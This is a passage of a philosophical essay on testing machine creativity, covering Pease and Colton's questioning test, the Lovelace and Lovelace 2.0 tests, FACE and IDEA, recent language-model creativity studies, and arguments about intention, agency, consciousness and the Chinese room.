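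Boden's "or" protects her test from much of this objection, since a program can pass on value alone. Someone who also wants to keep the indistinguishability criterion could reply that a human audience has good reasons to prefer human ways of working. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and they can learn more from a proof organised the way people think. OpenAI's team rewrote its paper for this reason. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and their colleague Ryan Williams also plan to help produce a version that people can read in full.

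This is the best reply available, but it is an argument for intelligibility, which is different from being indistinguishable from human work. Readers can learn from Anthropic's paper even though they can see from the label on its web page that AI generated most of the text. A proof written in a style that no person would use could also be clear.

Pease and Colton's objection also applies to the comparable-value criterion when the work is art. Boden requires people to see the work's value. In mathematics, a computer can help them by confirming that a strange-looking proof is correct. If a program made pictures to its own standard, as the bowerbird does with its wrappers, people would have no such help and could judge the pictures only by human taste. The program might therefore fail both criteria, however inventive it was.

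## Tests in which the judge sets the task

Under Boden's criteria, the judge doesn't set the task, but several researchers have proposed tests in which the judge does. A machine that prints stored poems would fail such a test if the judge asked for a poem about the judge's own cat. Other researchers have tried to replace Turing-style tests with ways of describing what a program creates and how people respond to it.

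### Questions for a painting program

In 2011 Pease and Colton suggested that an interrogator could try to tell a program from a human artist by making requests. They gave seven examples:

- Draw something in the style of Picasso.
- Change the rules of Impressionism, then draw something in the new style.
- Draw something that reflects your feelings about the war in Afghanistan.
- Draw something warm.
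- Pick out your best painting and say what makes it good.
- Name your influences.
- Say where your work belongs in the art world.

Changing the rules of Impressionism would be transformational creativity in Boden's terms, and the judge could then ask which rule the artist had changed. A program has to compare its own works to pick out its best painting, and AARON could not make that comparison. People answer "Draw something warm" using associations between heat, colour, food and company that nobody deliberately taught them, so the request is harder than it sounds. The Picasso request is an odd choice because it requires the kind of pastiche that Pease and Colton complained about elsewhere.

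The request about Afghanistan penalizes honesty if the program has no feelings about the war. The program must either pretend to have them or admit that it doesn't, which would reveal that it is a machine. Turing's game has the same problem, since he expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

Pease and Colton based their case for questioning on Hofstadter's argument that probing a program's behaviour deeply enough also probes its mechanism. For example, a child who has memorised the times tables up to twelve and a child who can multiply will both know 7 × 8, but only the second can work out 17 × 18. Similarly, asking a machine to rewrite its sonnet about spring to be about winter would expose one that had only stored the original.

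Hofstadter went further and claimed that any program that passed a truly deep test would match the brain's structures, down to the level where thinking really takes place. That claim is too strong, because two children can use different methods for the same multiplication and both get 306, and their answers alone may never show which method each one used. Their speed and mistakes might show it. Pease and Colton proposed leaving timing out of their test to avoid known problems with Turing's, but this would also remove some evidence about how a program works.

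Language models also count against the stronger claim. GPT-4.5 convinced most of Jones and Bergen's judges that it was the person, although its design is very different from a brain's. Hofstadter could reply that short conversations are not deep enough. But he would then need a way to judge a test's depth other than by whether only brain-like programs pass it.

Hofstadter also worried that the Turing test would encourage programmers to build ever flashier conversational front ends with little behind them. He wanted a prize "for advances in basic research, not a prize for window-dressing". An interrogator can guard against this by asking questions at the right level, but Hofstadter thought that would be hard. A painting program with a ready-made speech about its influences could satisfy a careless judge without painting any better.

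Pease and Colton also worried that the questioning test was too hard. No program in 2011 was close to passing it. When every program fails, researchers can't use the test to tell whether this year's version is better than last year's.

### The Lovelace test

Ten years earlier, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, had complained that Turing's test was bound to "cultivate tricksters". They proposed a test that depends on what the program's designer can explain, and named it after Ada Lovelace. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives its conditions. A program passes if and only if:

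1. It produces an output.
2. The output comes from processes that the program can repeat, not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced the output by appeal to its architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

The hardware condition excludes cases such as a faulty memory chip putting a striking word into a poem. The designer condition turns Lovelace's remark into a test. If the designer can explain the output, the machine has done only what somebody knew how to order it to do.

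This test is stricter than asking whether a machine can surprise us. Turing's machines surprised him because he had calculated carelessly, but they fail the test because he could find the reason by checking his work. Noll's Mondrian also fails, because his rules and his formula for pseudo-random numbers explain the position of every bar. The poem machine fails because its builder knows exactly where the poems came from.

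It is less clear whether anything passes the test. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, repeated the criticism that it is unbeatable, because anyone with the resources to build a program could explain its output if they had enough time. Even if the program learns, they could work out what data it must have learned from. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues almost the opposite, that generative neural networks come closer to passing because no human expert supplies their knowledge.

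The disagreement is largely about what counts as an explanation. Engineers can record every calculation and random choice that a neural network makes while it writes a poem, and repeating them will produce the same poem. The record explains the output in terms of architecture and core functions, but it doesn't show why the poem turns to winter in its last line. If such a record counts as an explanation, no neural network passes the test, and a person might not pass either if scientists could record the activity of all their neurons.

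If a system passes when its designer can't explain its artistic choices, neural networks pass far too easily. Designers can't trace how a large model produces most of what it writes, and a clumsy limerick may be as hard to trace as a good one. The test doesn't require quality or novelty, so the clumsy limerick would pass too.

The result also depends on how much the designers know. If they later learned to trace the poem's last line through the network, the poem would stop passing, although neither the poem nor the model had changed. A defender of the test could say that an explanation only has to be possible in principle, but then Riedl is probably right that no program can pass.

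*Self-recognition in conversational agents* also requires the system to distinguish itself from its creator and claim the work as its own. This would make the test little harder, since the poem machine's builder could program it to print "I wrote this" under every poem.

### Lovelace 2.0

In an interview with New Scientist (2014), Riedl called the Turing test too easy and said that creativity should be the benchmark for humanlike intelligence. His replacement for the Lovelace test does not depend on what the designer can explain. It has four conditions:

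1. The program creates an artefact of a given type, such as a story or a painting.
2. The artefact meets a set of constraints, which can be anything that natural language can express.
3. A human judge, who chose the type and the constraints, is satisfied that the artefact meets them.
4. A human referee has decided that the task is not unrealistic for an average person.

In Riedl's example, the judge asks for a love story about a boy and a girl. Aliens have to carry the boy off, and the girl has to save the world, helped by a cat that can talk. Suppose the judge adds these requirements one at a time. The program passes the first test by writing a story in which the boy falls in love, and the second by adding the abduction. The third test also requires the girl to save the world, but in the program's story she rescues only the boy. The program fails, so the judge stops before adding the talking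 cat.

The referee, who should be an expert on stories, would have allowed all of this because most people could make up such a plot, but would have vetoed a demand that the story also read the same backwards. The story doesn't have to be good, since Riedl excluded aesthetic judgements and asked for no more than an unskilled person could achieve.

To compare programs, several judges each run such a series, and a program's score is the average number of tests it passes. If a program first fails at test 3 with one judge, test 5 with another and test 7 with the last, it has passed 2, 4 and 6 tests, so its score is 4. Riedl's printed formula averages the numbers of the failed tests (3, 5 and 7) instead, which gives 5. This error raises every program's score by one, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

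The score measures gradual progress, as Pease and Colton demand. There is no pass mark, and a sceptical judge can always add another constraint. Letting the judge choose the constraints also makes stored work much less useful. If the judge picks four requirements from a list of 100, there are 3,921,225 possible combinations. One stored story might satisfy several of them, but the judge can also invent a requirement outside the list.

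The test's weakness is that the judge supplies many of the ideas. Riedl, not the program, thought of putting an alien abduction and a talking cat in the same love story. Boden allowed that we might withhold credit from a girl for her comparison if an adult had given her the key ideas, and we might withhold it from the program for the same reason. Each constraint the judge adds leaves the program less to invent but raises its score if it succeeds.

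The program still has to work out how a cat could help to save the world, and poets do something similar when they accept the rules of a sonnet. But the judge checks only whether the story meets the requirements, so an ingenious solution scores no higher than a dull one. A program could do very well with stories that nobody would enjoy or mistake for a person's, and so meet neither of Boden's criteria.

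### Following a program over time

In *Computing machinery and creativity*, Berrar and Schuster (2014) drew seven lessons from the history of the Turing test and argued against Turing-style tests of creativity, which they thought might raise unsolvable problems. They outlined a procedure that follows creativity as it unfolds and said it would allow more meaningful statistical testing.

A series of works, unlike a single work, can show whether a program repeats itself and whether its later works develop ideas from earlier ones. It also helps to separate skill from luck by showing whether the program makes one good picture in a hundred or ninety. But the judges would need to know who had changed the program while the series was being made. For example, AARON's style developed for decades, and Cohen was responsible for every change.

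A long series of poems can reveal sameness in a language model's output. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) draws on about 1.1 million generated poems and describes "creative mode collapse", in which models keep returning to the same few patterns. The researchers made no claim about the poems' quality, and they used simple requests without follow-up. A judge who could ask for something completely different might get more variety from the same models.

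### FACE and IDEA

Pease and Colton propose two models as their own alternative, which Colton, Charnley and Pease describe more fully in *Computational Creativity Theory*. The first, FACE, classifies what a program creates. Its letters stand for framing information, aesthetic measures, concepts and expressions of concepts. A program can produce any of these four or invent a new method for producing them, which makes eight kinds of creative act.

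Pease and Colton illustrate the categories with a Gustav Verbeek comic whose panels continue the story when turned upside down. The concept is a picture that makes sense both ways up, and a particular drawing is an expression of it. The aesthetic measure is the idea that art is better if it has different meanings from different viewpoints. Framing information would include Verbeek's account of his motives or the history of such pictures. Someone who invented a method for producing more such concepts might think of a picture that changes when turned on its side.

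Programs can then be compared by how many kinds of act they perform. AARON invented scenes and drew them, so it produced concepts and expressions. Colton's program The Painting Fool did both and, in one project, also generated its own mathematical measures of a good scene and used them to select what it painted. Under FACE, that version therefore ranks above AARON, which did not generate its own measures.

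FACE is a reasonable way to describe how much a program does for itself, but counting the categories of creative act a program performs doesn't show whether it performs any of them well. Under FACE, even multiplying two numbers counts as a creative act. In *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018) call all the ways of evaluating programs with FACE vague, and cite Anna Jordanous's finding that FACE ranked music improvisation programs in the opposite order to other methods.

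The second model, IDEA, measures a work's effect on an audience. Each person gives a rating *w* from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (strong liking), and another from 0 to 1 for how much effort they would put into understanding the work. Several formulas combine these ratings. The one for divisiveness is the average distance between each person's liking and the group's mean, *m*:

divisiveness = (1/*n*) × Σ|*wᵢ* − *m*|

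Suppose four people rate a painting 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The mean is 0, so the divisiveness is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If they all rate a second painting 0, its mean and divisiveness are both 0. Comparing only average ratings, as Gajewska's study did, would make the two paintings seem equally well liked, even though people disagreed about the first and were all indifferent to the second.

IDEA assumes an ideal audience that knows everything about how the program made the work. The audience does not rate how creative the program is, because that would make the measure circular, so IDEA measures impact instead. Pease and Colton had criticised Boden for confusing impact with creativity, but they avoid the confusion by using FACE to describe the program's creative acts. Lamb and colleagues had tried IDEA with non-expert raters in 2015, so Jordanous was not quite right to call it "to-date,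 unused" in *Should we pursue SOTA in Computational Creativity?* (2022), but it clearly had not become a standard method.

### How current models do

Chat assistants that also generate images can now attempt all seven of Pease and Colton's requests and revise the results when asked. In this respect they are far ahead of anything available in 2011. Most recent studies, however, use tests that resemble Riedl's constraints more than a conversation with an artist.

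*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses CS4, a set of 500 tasks. A model receives an instruction, an existing story and 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints, and must revise the story to meet them all while keeping it coherent. One task concerns identical twins who learn to live apart, and its constraints include different careers, alternating perspectives and a crucial case of mistaken identity. The number of constraints rises as in Lovelace 2.0, but GPT-4 is the judge instead of a person.

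*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) comes a little closer to questioning. The researchers gave six models 160 short-story tasks in two versions, one with all the requirements at once and one that introduced them gradually. The requirements covered features such as perspective, setting, tone, wording, length and the ending. These tasks test whether a model can follow instructions within a familiar form, which is easier than changing the form's rules and explaining the change.

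Another problem with using a model as the judge is that its instructions could raise or lower all the scores. *CreativityPrism* (2025) tells the model judging stories to be "extra harsh" and says that most answers should be negative. The small model OLMo2-7B scored 0.67 for its endings but only 0.08 for originality of form. Such scores can help compare models judged in the same way, but they don't show how a model would do with a human judge.

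Chakrabarty and colleagues' contest between models and trained writers provides better evidence, because people did the judging. General readers chose the untuned models' passages slightly more often than those of writers who had the same instructions. So on short tasks, models released in 2024 had probably already exceeded Riedl's standard of an average unskilled person. Newer models still need some prompting to vary their work. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each had to develop a set premise in 200 to 500 words. The researchers had to tell them to vary the length, because models given the same prompt repeatedly tend to write nearly the same number of words.

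### Whether the explanations are true

In 2011 Pease and Colton wrote that a program able to invent new ways of explaining its work would be more sophisticated than any then available. Language models now explain their work when asked, but a convincing explanation may not describe how the model produced the work.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines a case in which Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote a short poem about elephants and described its "creative process". A person given the same request would probably recall the thoughts and feelings they had while writing. The paper argues that Gemini's answer is not a valid example of introspection. Models learn from many human accounts of writing, so they can produce a plausible one regardless of what happened inside them.

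One way to check would be to give a model somebody else's poem, tell it that the poem is its own, and ask how it wrote the poem. If the answer were as detailed and confident as usual, the model's accounts of its own poems would be poor evidence of how it wrote them.

*QUIET* (2026) raises the same difficulty about models that judge creative writing. A model can give sensible reasons for a score even if the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations don't depend on the constraints it mentions. Hofstadter feared this kind of window dressing, but the conversation is now often the most impressive part of the system.

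Human artists don't always explain their work accurately either. Colton and colleagues allow a program's framing information to obscure how it made a work, so that the audience has more to interpret. Asking artists to explain their best painting therefore tests whether they can talk well about art, which is a different skill from painting.

Asking for further reasons may not help. Lamb and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which someone asks a program why it made a creative decision, then asks "why?" about each answer. Its proposers thought that every existing program would eventually have to answer that its programmer had told it to. Lamb and colleagues doubted that people would do much better, since people also do many creative things because somebody told them to. A language model can keep giving new reasons as long as the questioner keeps asking, whether or not any of those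 reasons played a part in the decision.

Asking for a revision is more informative. If a model's stated reason for pairing "grey" with "grand" is the sound, the judge can ask for a different colour that keeps the effect. A good answer shows that the model can apply that principle. To find out whether the principle also guided the first version, researchers would have to examine what happened inside the model as it wrote.

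## Identical works by different makers

Suppose a person writes a short poem, and a program that has never received a copy of it prints the same words in the same order. A reader who knows nothing about the makers has to judge the two poems alike, because the texts are identical. If only one maker was creative, nobody can tell which by reading the poem.

### The argument in steps

The example leads to a general argument against output-level tests of creativity:

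1. Two makers could produce identical poems.
2. One maker could be creative in producing the poem while the other is not.
3. An output-level test takes account only of the poem, so it gives both makers the same result.
4. Such a test would therefore be wrong about one of them, however carefully the judges read.

The argument requires only that two makers could produce identical poems, even though this would be extremely unlikely for a long poem. An output-level test ignores the maker by definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that one maker could be creative and the other not. The claim that they could differ in this way assumes that a maker's creativity depends, at least partly, on how the work came about.

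Boden's definitions commit her to this premise because P-creativity depends on which ideas the maker had already had, and H-creativity also depends on dates. If one poem appeared fifty years after the other, only the earlier one could be H-creative.

The argument so far applies just as well to two people, one of whom composed the poem while the other half-remembered it from school and mistook it for a new idea. To argue that computers can't be creative, someone must also explain how a creative work has to come about and show that no program could work that way.

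In *The Creative Mind*, Boden contrasts artificial light with an artificial five-pound note. The light is real light, whatever produces it, but the note is not a real one, even if nobody can tell the difference, because the bank didn't issue it. People who say that a computer could never really be creative, whatever it produced, think that creativity is like the banknote.

### Works as achievements

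In *Artistic Crimes*, his 1979 essay on forgery, the philosopher Denis Dutton gave a general reason to care about a work's origins. He held that every work of art is in a sense a performance, and that we admire what its maker achieved. One of his examples is a piano recording that thrills a listener with its speed, until the listener learns that an engineer sped it up. The recording sounds the same, but the pianist never played at the speed the listener admired.

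Arielli and Manovich, in *AI-aesthetics and the Anthropocentric Myth of Creativity*, make a similar point about the computer-made Mondrian. The program copied the form of the finished painting but not the process that led Mondrian to abstraction. Their other example is Lucio Fontana, who exhibited canvases he had cut with a knife. A robotic arm could easily make the same cut, so people must admire Fontana for more than the look of the canvas. Arielli and Manovich call this additional value artistic value, and distinguish it from aesthetic value. Boden's comparable-value criterion mentions only aesthetic value, so a program can meet it without achieving what Mondrian did.

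Dutton's view allows for achievements by machines, but it implies that the same result can be a greater achievement for one maker than for another. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is a feat for a person without pencil and paper but not for a calculator, though both give the same answer.

Duede (2026), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, draws a related distinction in research between creative approaches and creative products. He argues from two cases in mathematics that some uses of AI displace the creative use of a discipline's expertise, and that this could lower the value of the pursuit. A theorem is equally true either way, so any loss must lie in how people reached it.

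Arielli and Manovich also present a sceptical view, on which people call a process creative when they don't understand it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that commentators called unusually creative, although the program had chosen it by the same method as all its other moves. The sceptical view explains some of our surprise at machines. But musicians who have analysed how Bach built his fugues don't usually think him less creative, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

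### Accidents and intentions

Many philosophers hold that a creative maker must act intentionally. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) set out the main arguments for this requirement and argue against it. They take acting intentionally to mean pursuing goals that the maker consciously represents and desires.

In the philosopher Berys Gaut's best-known example, someone walking through a studio knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. A painter could have made an identical work on purpose, but Gaut says the person who spilled the paints was not creative, because the painting was "purely the product of luck". Gaut also denies that a tree is creative when it grows an elegant canopy of leaves, because it has no beliefs or desires and so isn't acting.

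Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes appeal to the way people talk. If someone called a sunset creative, we would think they were talking nonsense, because no agent made it. They also argue that calling someone creative is praise, and that people deserve praise only for what they are responsible for. A computer without intentions would be neither an agent nor responsible for what it made, so by these arguments it would not be creative.

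The spilled paint example shows that luck isn't creativity, but it doesn't show that intention is necessary. A language model that writes a competent poem on almost any subject isn't merely lucky. The argument from praise is even weaker, because people praise a racehorse for its speed and a singer for a beautiful natural voice without holding either responsible for the gift. Pearson and colleagues also note that people call the design of a torture device creative, which isn't moral praise.

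Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, defends the requirement against the latest systems. She accepts that following rules can be creative and that generative AI produces genuinely new things, but argues that its rules only *model* some functions of agency and cannot make the system an agent.

Cases such as a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet, support her argument, but a simulated calculator really does add. Her argument therefore depends on whether a simulation of agency has real agency, as a simulated calculator does real addition, or only models it, as a simulated storm models rain. This is roughly what the two sides disagree about.

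*Creativity, Agency, and AI* sets out the case against machine creativity: creativity requires agency, agency is the capacity for intentional action, and intentional action seems to require mental states that a machine lacks. The paper argues that this case is less straightforward than it looks. One common objection is that a system is an agent if it pursues goals, whether or not it is conscious. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can justifiably attribute intentions to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Tom McClelland, whom Pearson and colleagues quote, thinks this objection leads only to a "dialectical stalemate", because each side can keep its own definition of agency.

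Others accept that creativity needs intentions and attribute them to the people who built, trained or prompted the system. Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people could foresee what it would produce. But as with AARON, failing to foresee a picture doesn't settle who deserves credit for it.

Gaut also requires what he calls flair, and he rejects AI creativity partly because he thinks machines lack it. Helliwell (2026) argues in *Can AI Create with flair?* that a machine could have it. If she is right, Gaut's case against machines has to rest on agency.

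### Creativity without agency

Some recent philosophers have tried to exclude lucky accidents without requiring intentions. Peter Langland-Hassan compares a creative mind to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums it, the strings harmonize because of the tuning and not by accident, even though the guitar has no intentions. He suggests that training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and that genes and experience have tuned the songwriter Neil Young, so songs can come from Young's subconscious without being either planned or flukes.

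Pearson and colleagues think this is close to the truth but incomplete. A machine that painted one good picture and then broke down might have been lucky, and a machine that kept producing the same picture would be tuned but not creative. They propose that creativity is an ability. A creative system has produced at least one new and valuable thing, and its internal organisation lets it produce more by a process that isn't merely random. Intentions are good evidence of this ability, especially in people, but are not part of it.

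This account handles the spilled paint case well, because the painter could make a second good painting, while the clumsy visitor couldn't do so by knocking over more paint. It also fits Boden's observation that much creative thinking is unconscious. If artists often can't say what they were aiming at until they have finished, strictly requiring conscious intention would exclude some of the artists the requirement was meant to describe.

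Pearson and colleagues go too far, though, when they say we would call a black box creative if it repeatedly produced masterpieces. The machine that prints stored poems does that. We might call it creative before opening it, but we would change our minds afterwards. Their own theory supports this change, since the machine cannot produce anything new.

They also equate "non-random" with "goal-directed", which conflicts with one of their examples. They say people call evolution creative because it has generated so many original forms of life. Natural selection isn't random, but it has no goal. If evolution is creative, creativity needs neither intentions nor goals.

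Part of their case rests on how often people use the phrase "creative AI". They counted it in English-language books and online news, and found a sharp rise in books from about 2017. They concede that some of these passages may deny that AI is creative. The phrase can also name a type of software, just as "creative department" names part of a company without praising it. Both counts stop in 2022, so they provide very little evidence of how people describe today's models.

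Pearson and colleagues also discuss a 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi, which suggests a closer connection between creativity and agency. People rated both the agency and the creativity of artificial systems well below those of humans, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. This suggests that people don't separate the two as neatly as Pearson and colleagues do, though it doesn't show that they regard agency as a requirement for creativity.

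Output-level tests remain inadequate even if creativity doesn't require agency. On the ability account, two makers of identical works can still differ in creativity, because one may have the ability while the other was lucky. Most of the disagreement about generative AI is therefore about *which* facts behind a work matter.

### Having something to say

In her 2010 essay for the National Humanities Center, Boden listed another common reason for denying that computers are creative: art expresses human experience and communicates it to others, so a machine's output doesn't count. In the comments, the philosopher Anthony O'Hear took a related view, writing that a genuinely creative mind "has something of value to say" to other people and to the culture. He doubted that anyone could understand this by studying only how computers or brains work, because creativity has value within a shared way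 of life.

Boden replied that a shared way of life influences people's creations through the memories and associations in each person's head. She thought a computer could model these in principle, but that in most fields, especially literature, they were too complex to model in practice.

Her reply explains how culture gets into a poem, but O'Hear could still say that a poem has to come from somebody. Suppose the two identical poems describe a father's death, and a grieving daughter wrote one while a program produced the other. Readers of the daughter's poem learn something about her and can write back to her. Readers of the program's poem may be just as moved, but they have not heard from a bereaved person.

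This is a good reason to value the daughter's poem more, but not to say that only she was creative. A novelist can invent a convincing bereavement without having suffered one. A poet who burns every poem before anyone reads it has communicated nothing, but may still have had brilliant ideas. The argument is also much weaker for mathematics, where a reader mainly wants to learn about the theorem.

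### Bringsjord's argument from consciousness

Bringsjord's 1994 commentary, published with Bundy's, contains a short argument that no computer can be creative:

1. Creativity requires consciousness in the sense of inner experience, so that there is something it is like to be the creator.
2. No computer could ever be conscious in this sense.
3. Therefore no computer can ever be creative.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Bringsjord mostly referred readers to other philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and John Searle, for the claim that no computer could be conscious. To support the claim that creativity requires consciousness, he argued that an author of sophisticated fiction has to adopt the characters' points of view, and that whoever adopts a point of view must have one.

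Bringsjord's argument uses "point of view" in two senses. The first is keeping track of what each character knows, wants and would notice, which a writer has to do and a system could do without feeling anything. The second is having inner experience. The argument moves from the first sense to the second without showing that the first requires the second.

Bringsjord's argument also conflicts with another part of his commentary. To show that computers could obviously *appear* creative, he imagined future machines that write novels like Balzac's. If sophisticated fiction requires inner experience and no computer can have it, those machines are impossible. He could say that they only seem to write novels, but a text that reads like Balzac is sophisticated fiction whatever produced it.

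He also cited his three years leading a well-funded attempt to build a storytelling program with the techniques Boden recommended. Its failure strengthened his belief that computers could not be conscious. Tuned language models have since written short passages that won over trained writers. This makes the failure of one project in the 1990s poor evidence about what computers can never do, though it doesn't prove that a model can write a great novel.

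Boden had already answered an argument of this kind by separating two senses of "conscious", self-reflective evaluation and felt experience. Creativity requires the first because it includes judging whether a new idea is interesting or better than the last one. She thought computers could be conscious in this sense, and pointed to AM, a program that assessed whether its new mathematical concepts were interesting enough to pursue. She thought it wasn't obvious that creativity needs felt experience or that computers must lack it, and called these "very iffy ifs".

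Bringsjord considered this response dangerous because many philosophers had argued that computers can't be conscious. But Boden doesn't have to refute them, because a computer without inner experience could still be creative if creativity requires only the ability to evaluate ideas.

### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, is a case of identical outputs. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with slips of paper covered in Chinese characters, which are meaningless shapes to him. People pass more slips through a window, and a rule book in English tells him which characters to pass back. To the Chinese speakers outside, his slips are sensible answers to their questions, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers.

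Searle concludes that running a program can't produce understanding, because a program only matches symbols by their shape. If that is right, the maker of a poem produced in his Chinese room doesn't understand it, even though its readers do. Anyone who thinks a creative poet must understand the poem will then conclude that no program can be a creative poet.

An obvious objection is that nobody could learn what a dish tastes like by shuffling paper. Searle answers by imagining the room inside a giant robot, with cameras that supply the incoming shapes and limbs that respond to the outgoing ones. He would still be following the rule book and would not know that the robot was eating egg foo-yong.

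Boden made three replies in *The Creative Mind*:

- A program is more than a set of formal rules. When it runs on a computer, its instructions make things happen, and these causal powers give it "a toehold in semantics".
- Searle chose the wrong comparison. A running program resembles his understanding of the English rule book, because English words set off processes in his mind just as instructions set off processes in a machine.
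- It is a mistake to look for a sharp line between machines that understand and machines that don't. We should ask what a system has to be able to do in order to understand, and the answer includes a great many things.

The comparison with English is the least convincing of Boden's replies. Searle knows what the English words mean, whereas a processor carries out an instruction because engineers built it to. Boden admitted that the understanding she had in mind was minimal, such as knowing how to compare two symbols. She said that BORIS, a story-reading program of the time, did not really know what a telephone was, let alone jealousy. Her replies show that Searle was too quick to deny programs any understanding at all, but not that a program could understand a love poem.

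Her advice to ask what a system can do has aged better. Today's language models connect words in far more ways than BORIS did, and many can also process images. People still dispute whether that amounts to understanding jealousy, but they can at least test particular abilities, such as recognising jealousy in a story that never names it. Tests of behaviour can't settle the disagreement with Searle, who would reply that no list of such abilities is enough because the person in the room could have them all.

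Colton and colleagues ask instead whether people could *perceive* the computer in the room as creative, and suggest that people would be more likely to if it explained how it made its decisions. This may be true, but it means that observers want to know what goes on inside the room, which they can't learn from a test based only on output.

### Boden's answer to the fourth Lovelace question

Boden leaned towards answering no to the fourth question but left it undecided. Besides the arguments from consciousness and from Searle's room, she considered two other reasons for saying no. One is that silicon may be the wrong material for a mind. She granted that this might be so, but found no evidence for it. To her, it seemed as absurd that brain tissue could support intelligence as that metal and silicon could, since sodium, for example, does not obviously explain intelligence.

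Boden called her other reason the non-human argument. It is a refusal to give computers the standing that people have, rather than a claim about what computers are like. She thought that if we accepted a computer poet as really intelligent, we would have to consider its interests. If it asked for a good analogy for winter, we ought, within reason, to stop what we were doing and help. It would be wrong to deceive it without good cause, and we could trust what it told us.

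English courts had already faced simpler versions of this problem. A magistrate acquitted a man who had lifted the arm of a car-park machine without paying, ruling that nobody can deceive a machine. In another case, the prosecution relied on a bank computer's list of banknote numbers. The judge held that a computer can't have knowledge of anything, and the accused went free. Boden found both results unsatisfactory, but thought that changing the law would raise moral questions as well as factual ones.

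In Boden's view, the facts alone can't settle whether a computer is really creative, because calling it creative is partly a decision to admit it to our moral community. She suspected that people's decision might depend on something as superficial as whether the machine had fur and an attractive voice. In 2009 she added that the question also depends on unsolved problems about meaning and consciousness, and told even her youngest readers not to expect a definitive answer in their lifetimes.

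The link with morality is plausible for intelligence, at least if an intelligent machine would have interests of its own, but much less plausible for creativity. In the same 2009 article, Boden described biological evolution as "a hugely creative process", and nobody thinks we owe evolution honesty or help with its work. She could say that evolution is creative only in a looser sense, but she would then need to explain what the stricter sense adds, and would probably have to appeal again to intentions, understanding or consciousness.

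If Boden is right that whether a program is creative is partly a matter of decision, then neither its output nor its inner workings can fully settle the question. An engineer who could follow every step the program took in writing a poem would know how the poem came about, but would still have to decide whether to call that creative.

### Judging people by what they do

The most natural defence of output-level tests is that we can judge people only by their output. We can't look into a poet's mind, so we read the poems. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine, just as it would be with thinking, where Turing noted our polite convention that everyone thinks.

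But we rarely judge people by their output alone. When we read a stranger's poem, we already know that people have experiences much like our own, that they can't memorise whole libraries and that most of them don't steal poems. If we discover that the stranger copied the poem, we withdraw the credit, although the words haven't changed. We usually treat a poem as evidence of creativity and change our minds when better evidence appears. Treating machines equally would mean judging their poems in the same way.

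### What a series of works can show

A work can be evidence of how it was made without proving it. Smoke is good evidence of fire, even though a machine can make smoke without one. The identical poems show that a work doesn't define whether its maker was creative, but they don't show how strong the evidence from a work can be.

New evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If a painter produces a good canvas half the time and spilled paint does so once in a thousand spills, one good canvas multiplies the odds in favour of the painter by 0.5/0.001 = 500. Two independent ones multiply them by 500² = 250,000. A series of good works can therefore rule out luck almost completely.

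A run of good poems does not rule out a machine that prints other people's stored work. If a poet writes a good poem half the time and the machine prints one every time, each good poem halves the odds in favour of the poet. Ten in a row shift the odds by a factor of 1,024 towards the machine. Responses to requests that nobody could have prepared for are much better evidence, and to that extent Hofstadter is right that probing behaviour can reveal the mechanism behind it.

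Pearson and colleagues list several other kinds of evidence for creative ability. A maker might announce an intention and then carry it out, explain the work afterwards, or adapt to obstacles. Knowing that someone designed the system to produce new and valuable things is also evidence. They also list controlled unpredictability, but this is weak evidence by itself, since a user can make many language models less predictable by changing one setting.

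How much a series of works can show depends on what creativity requires:

| What a creative maker needs | Can makers of identical poems differ? | What many good, varied poems show |
|---|---|---|
| An idea new to the maker | Yes | Little, unless we know what the maker started with |
| An ability to produce new and valuable work | Yes | That luck is very unlikely, but not that the work is the maker's own |
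| Intentional agency | Yes | Something about people, but disputed for programs |
| Inner experience | Yes | Nothing that both sides accept as evidence about programs |

### Creativity in the work or in the audience

One can also reject the premise that origins matter. The psychologist Teresa Amabile, whom Pearson and colleagues quote, holds that judges of creativity "shouldn't need to know where a product came from". For her, a product is creative if the judges find it novel for its field and appropriate to its purpose. On this view, the identical poems are equally creative, and the argument against output-level tests fails at its second step.

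This position is consistent and suits people who only want good designs or good poems. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) distinguish an ontological perspective from a functionalist one, which is similar to this position and looks at observable features of creative outputs. Someone can call a poem creative without believing that its maker was creative.

On this view, the canvas under the spilled paint is a creative painting too, which Pearson and colleagues think departs too far from how people use the word "creative". Judging creativity Amabile's way also requires more than the work itself, because judges can't tell whether a poem is novel without knowing which poems came before it. If the identical poems appeared fifty years apart, the later one would no longer be novel for its field, so Amabile has to consider when a poem appeared even though she can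 ignore how it came about.

A different defence places creativity in the audience's response. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Colton and colleagues similarly compare creativity to colour, which depends on how an object looks to people as well as on its physical properties. They treat "X is creative" as shorthand for saying that most people perceive X as creative. If so, asking an audience is the right way to test for creativity.

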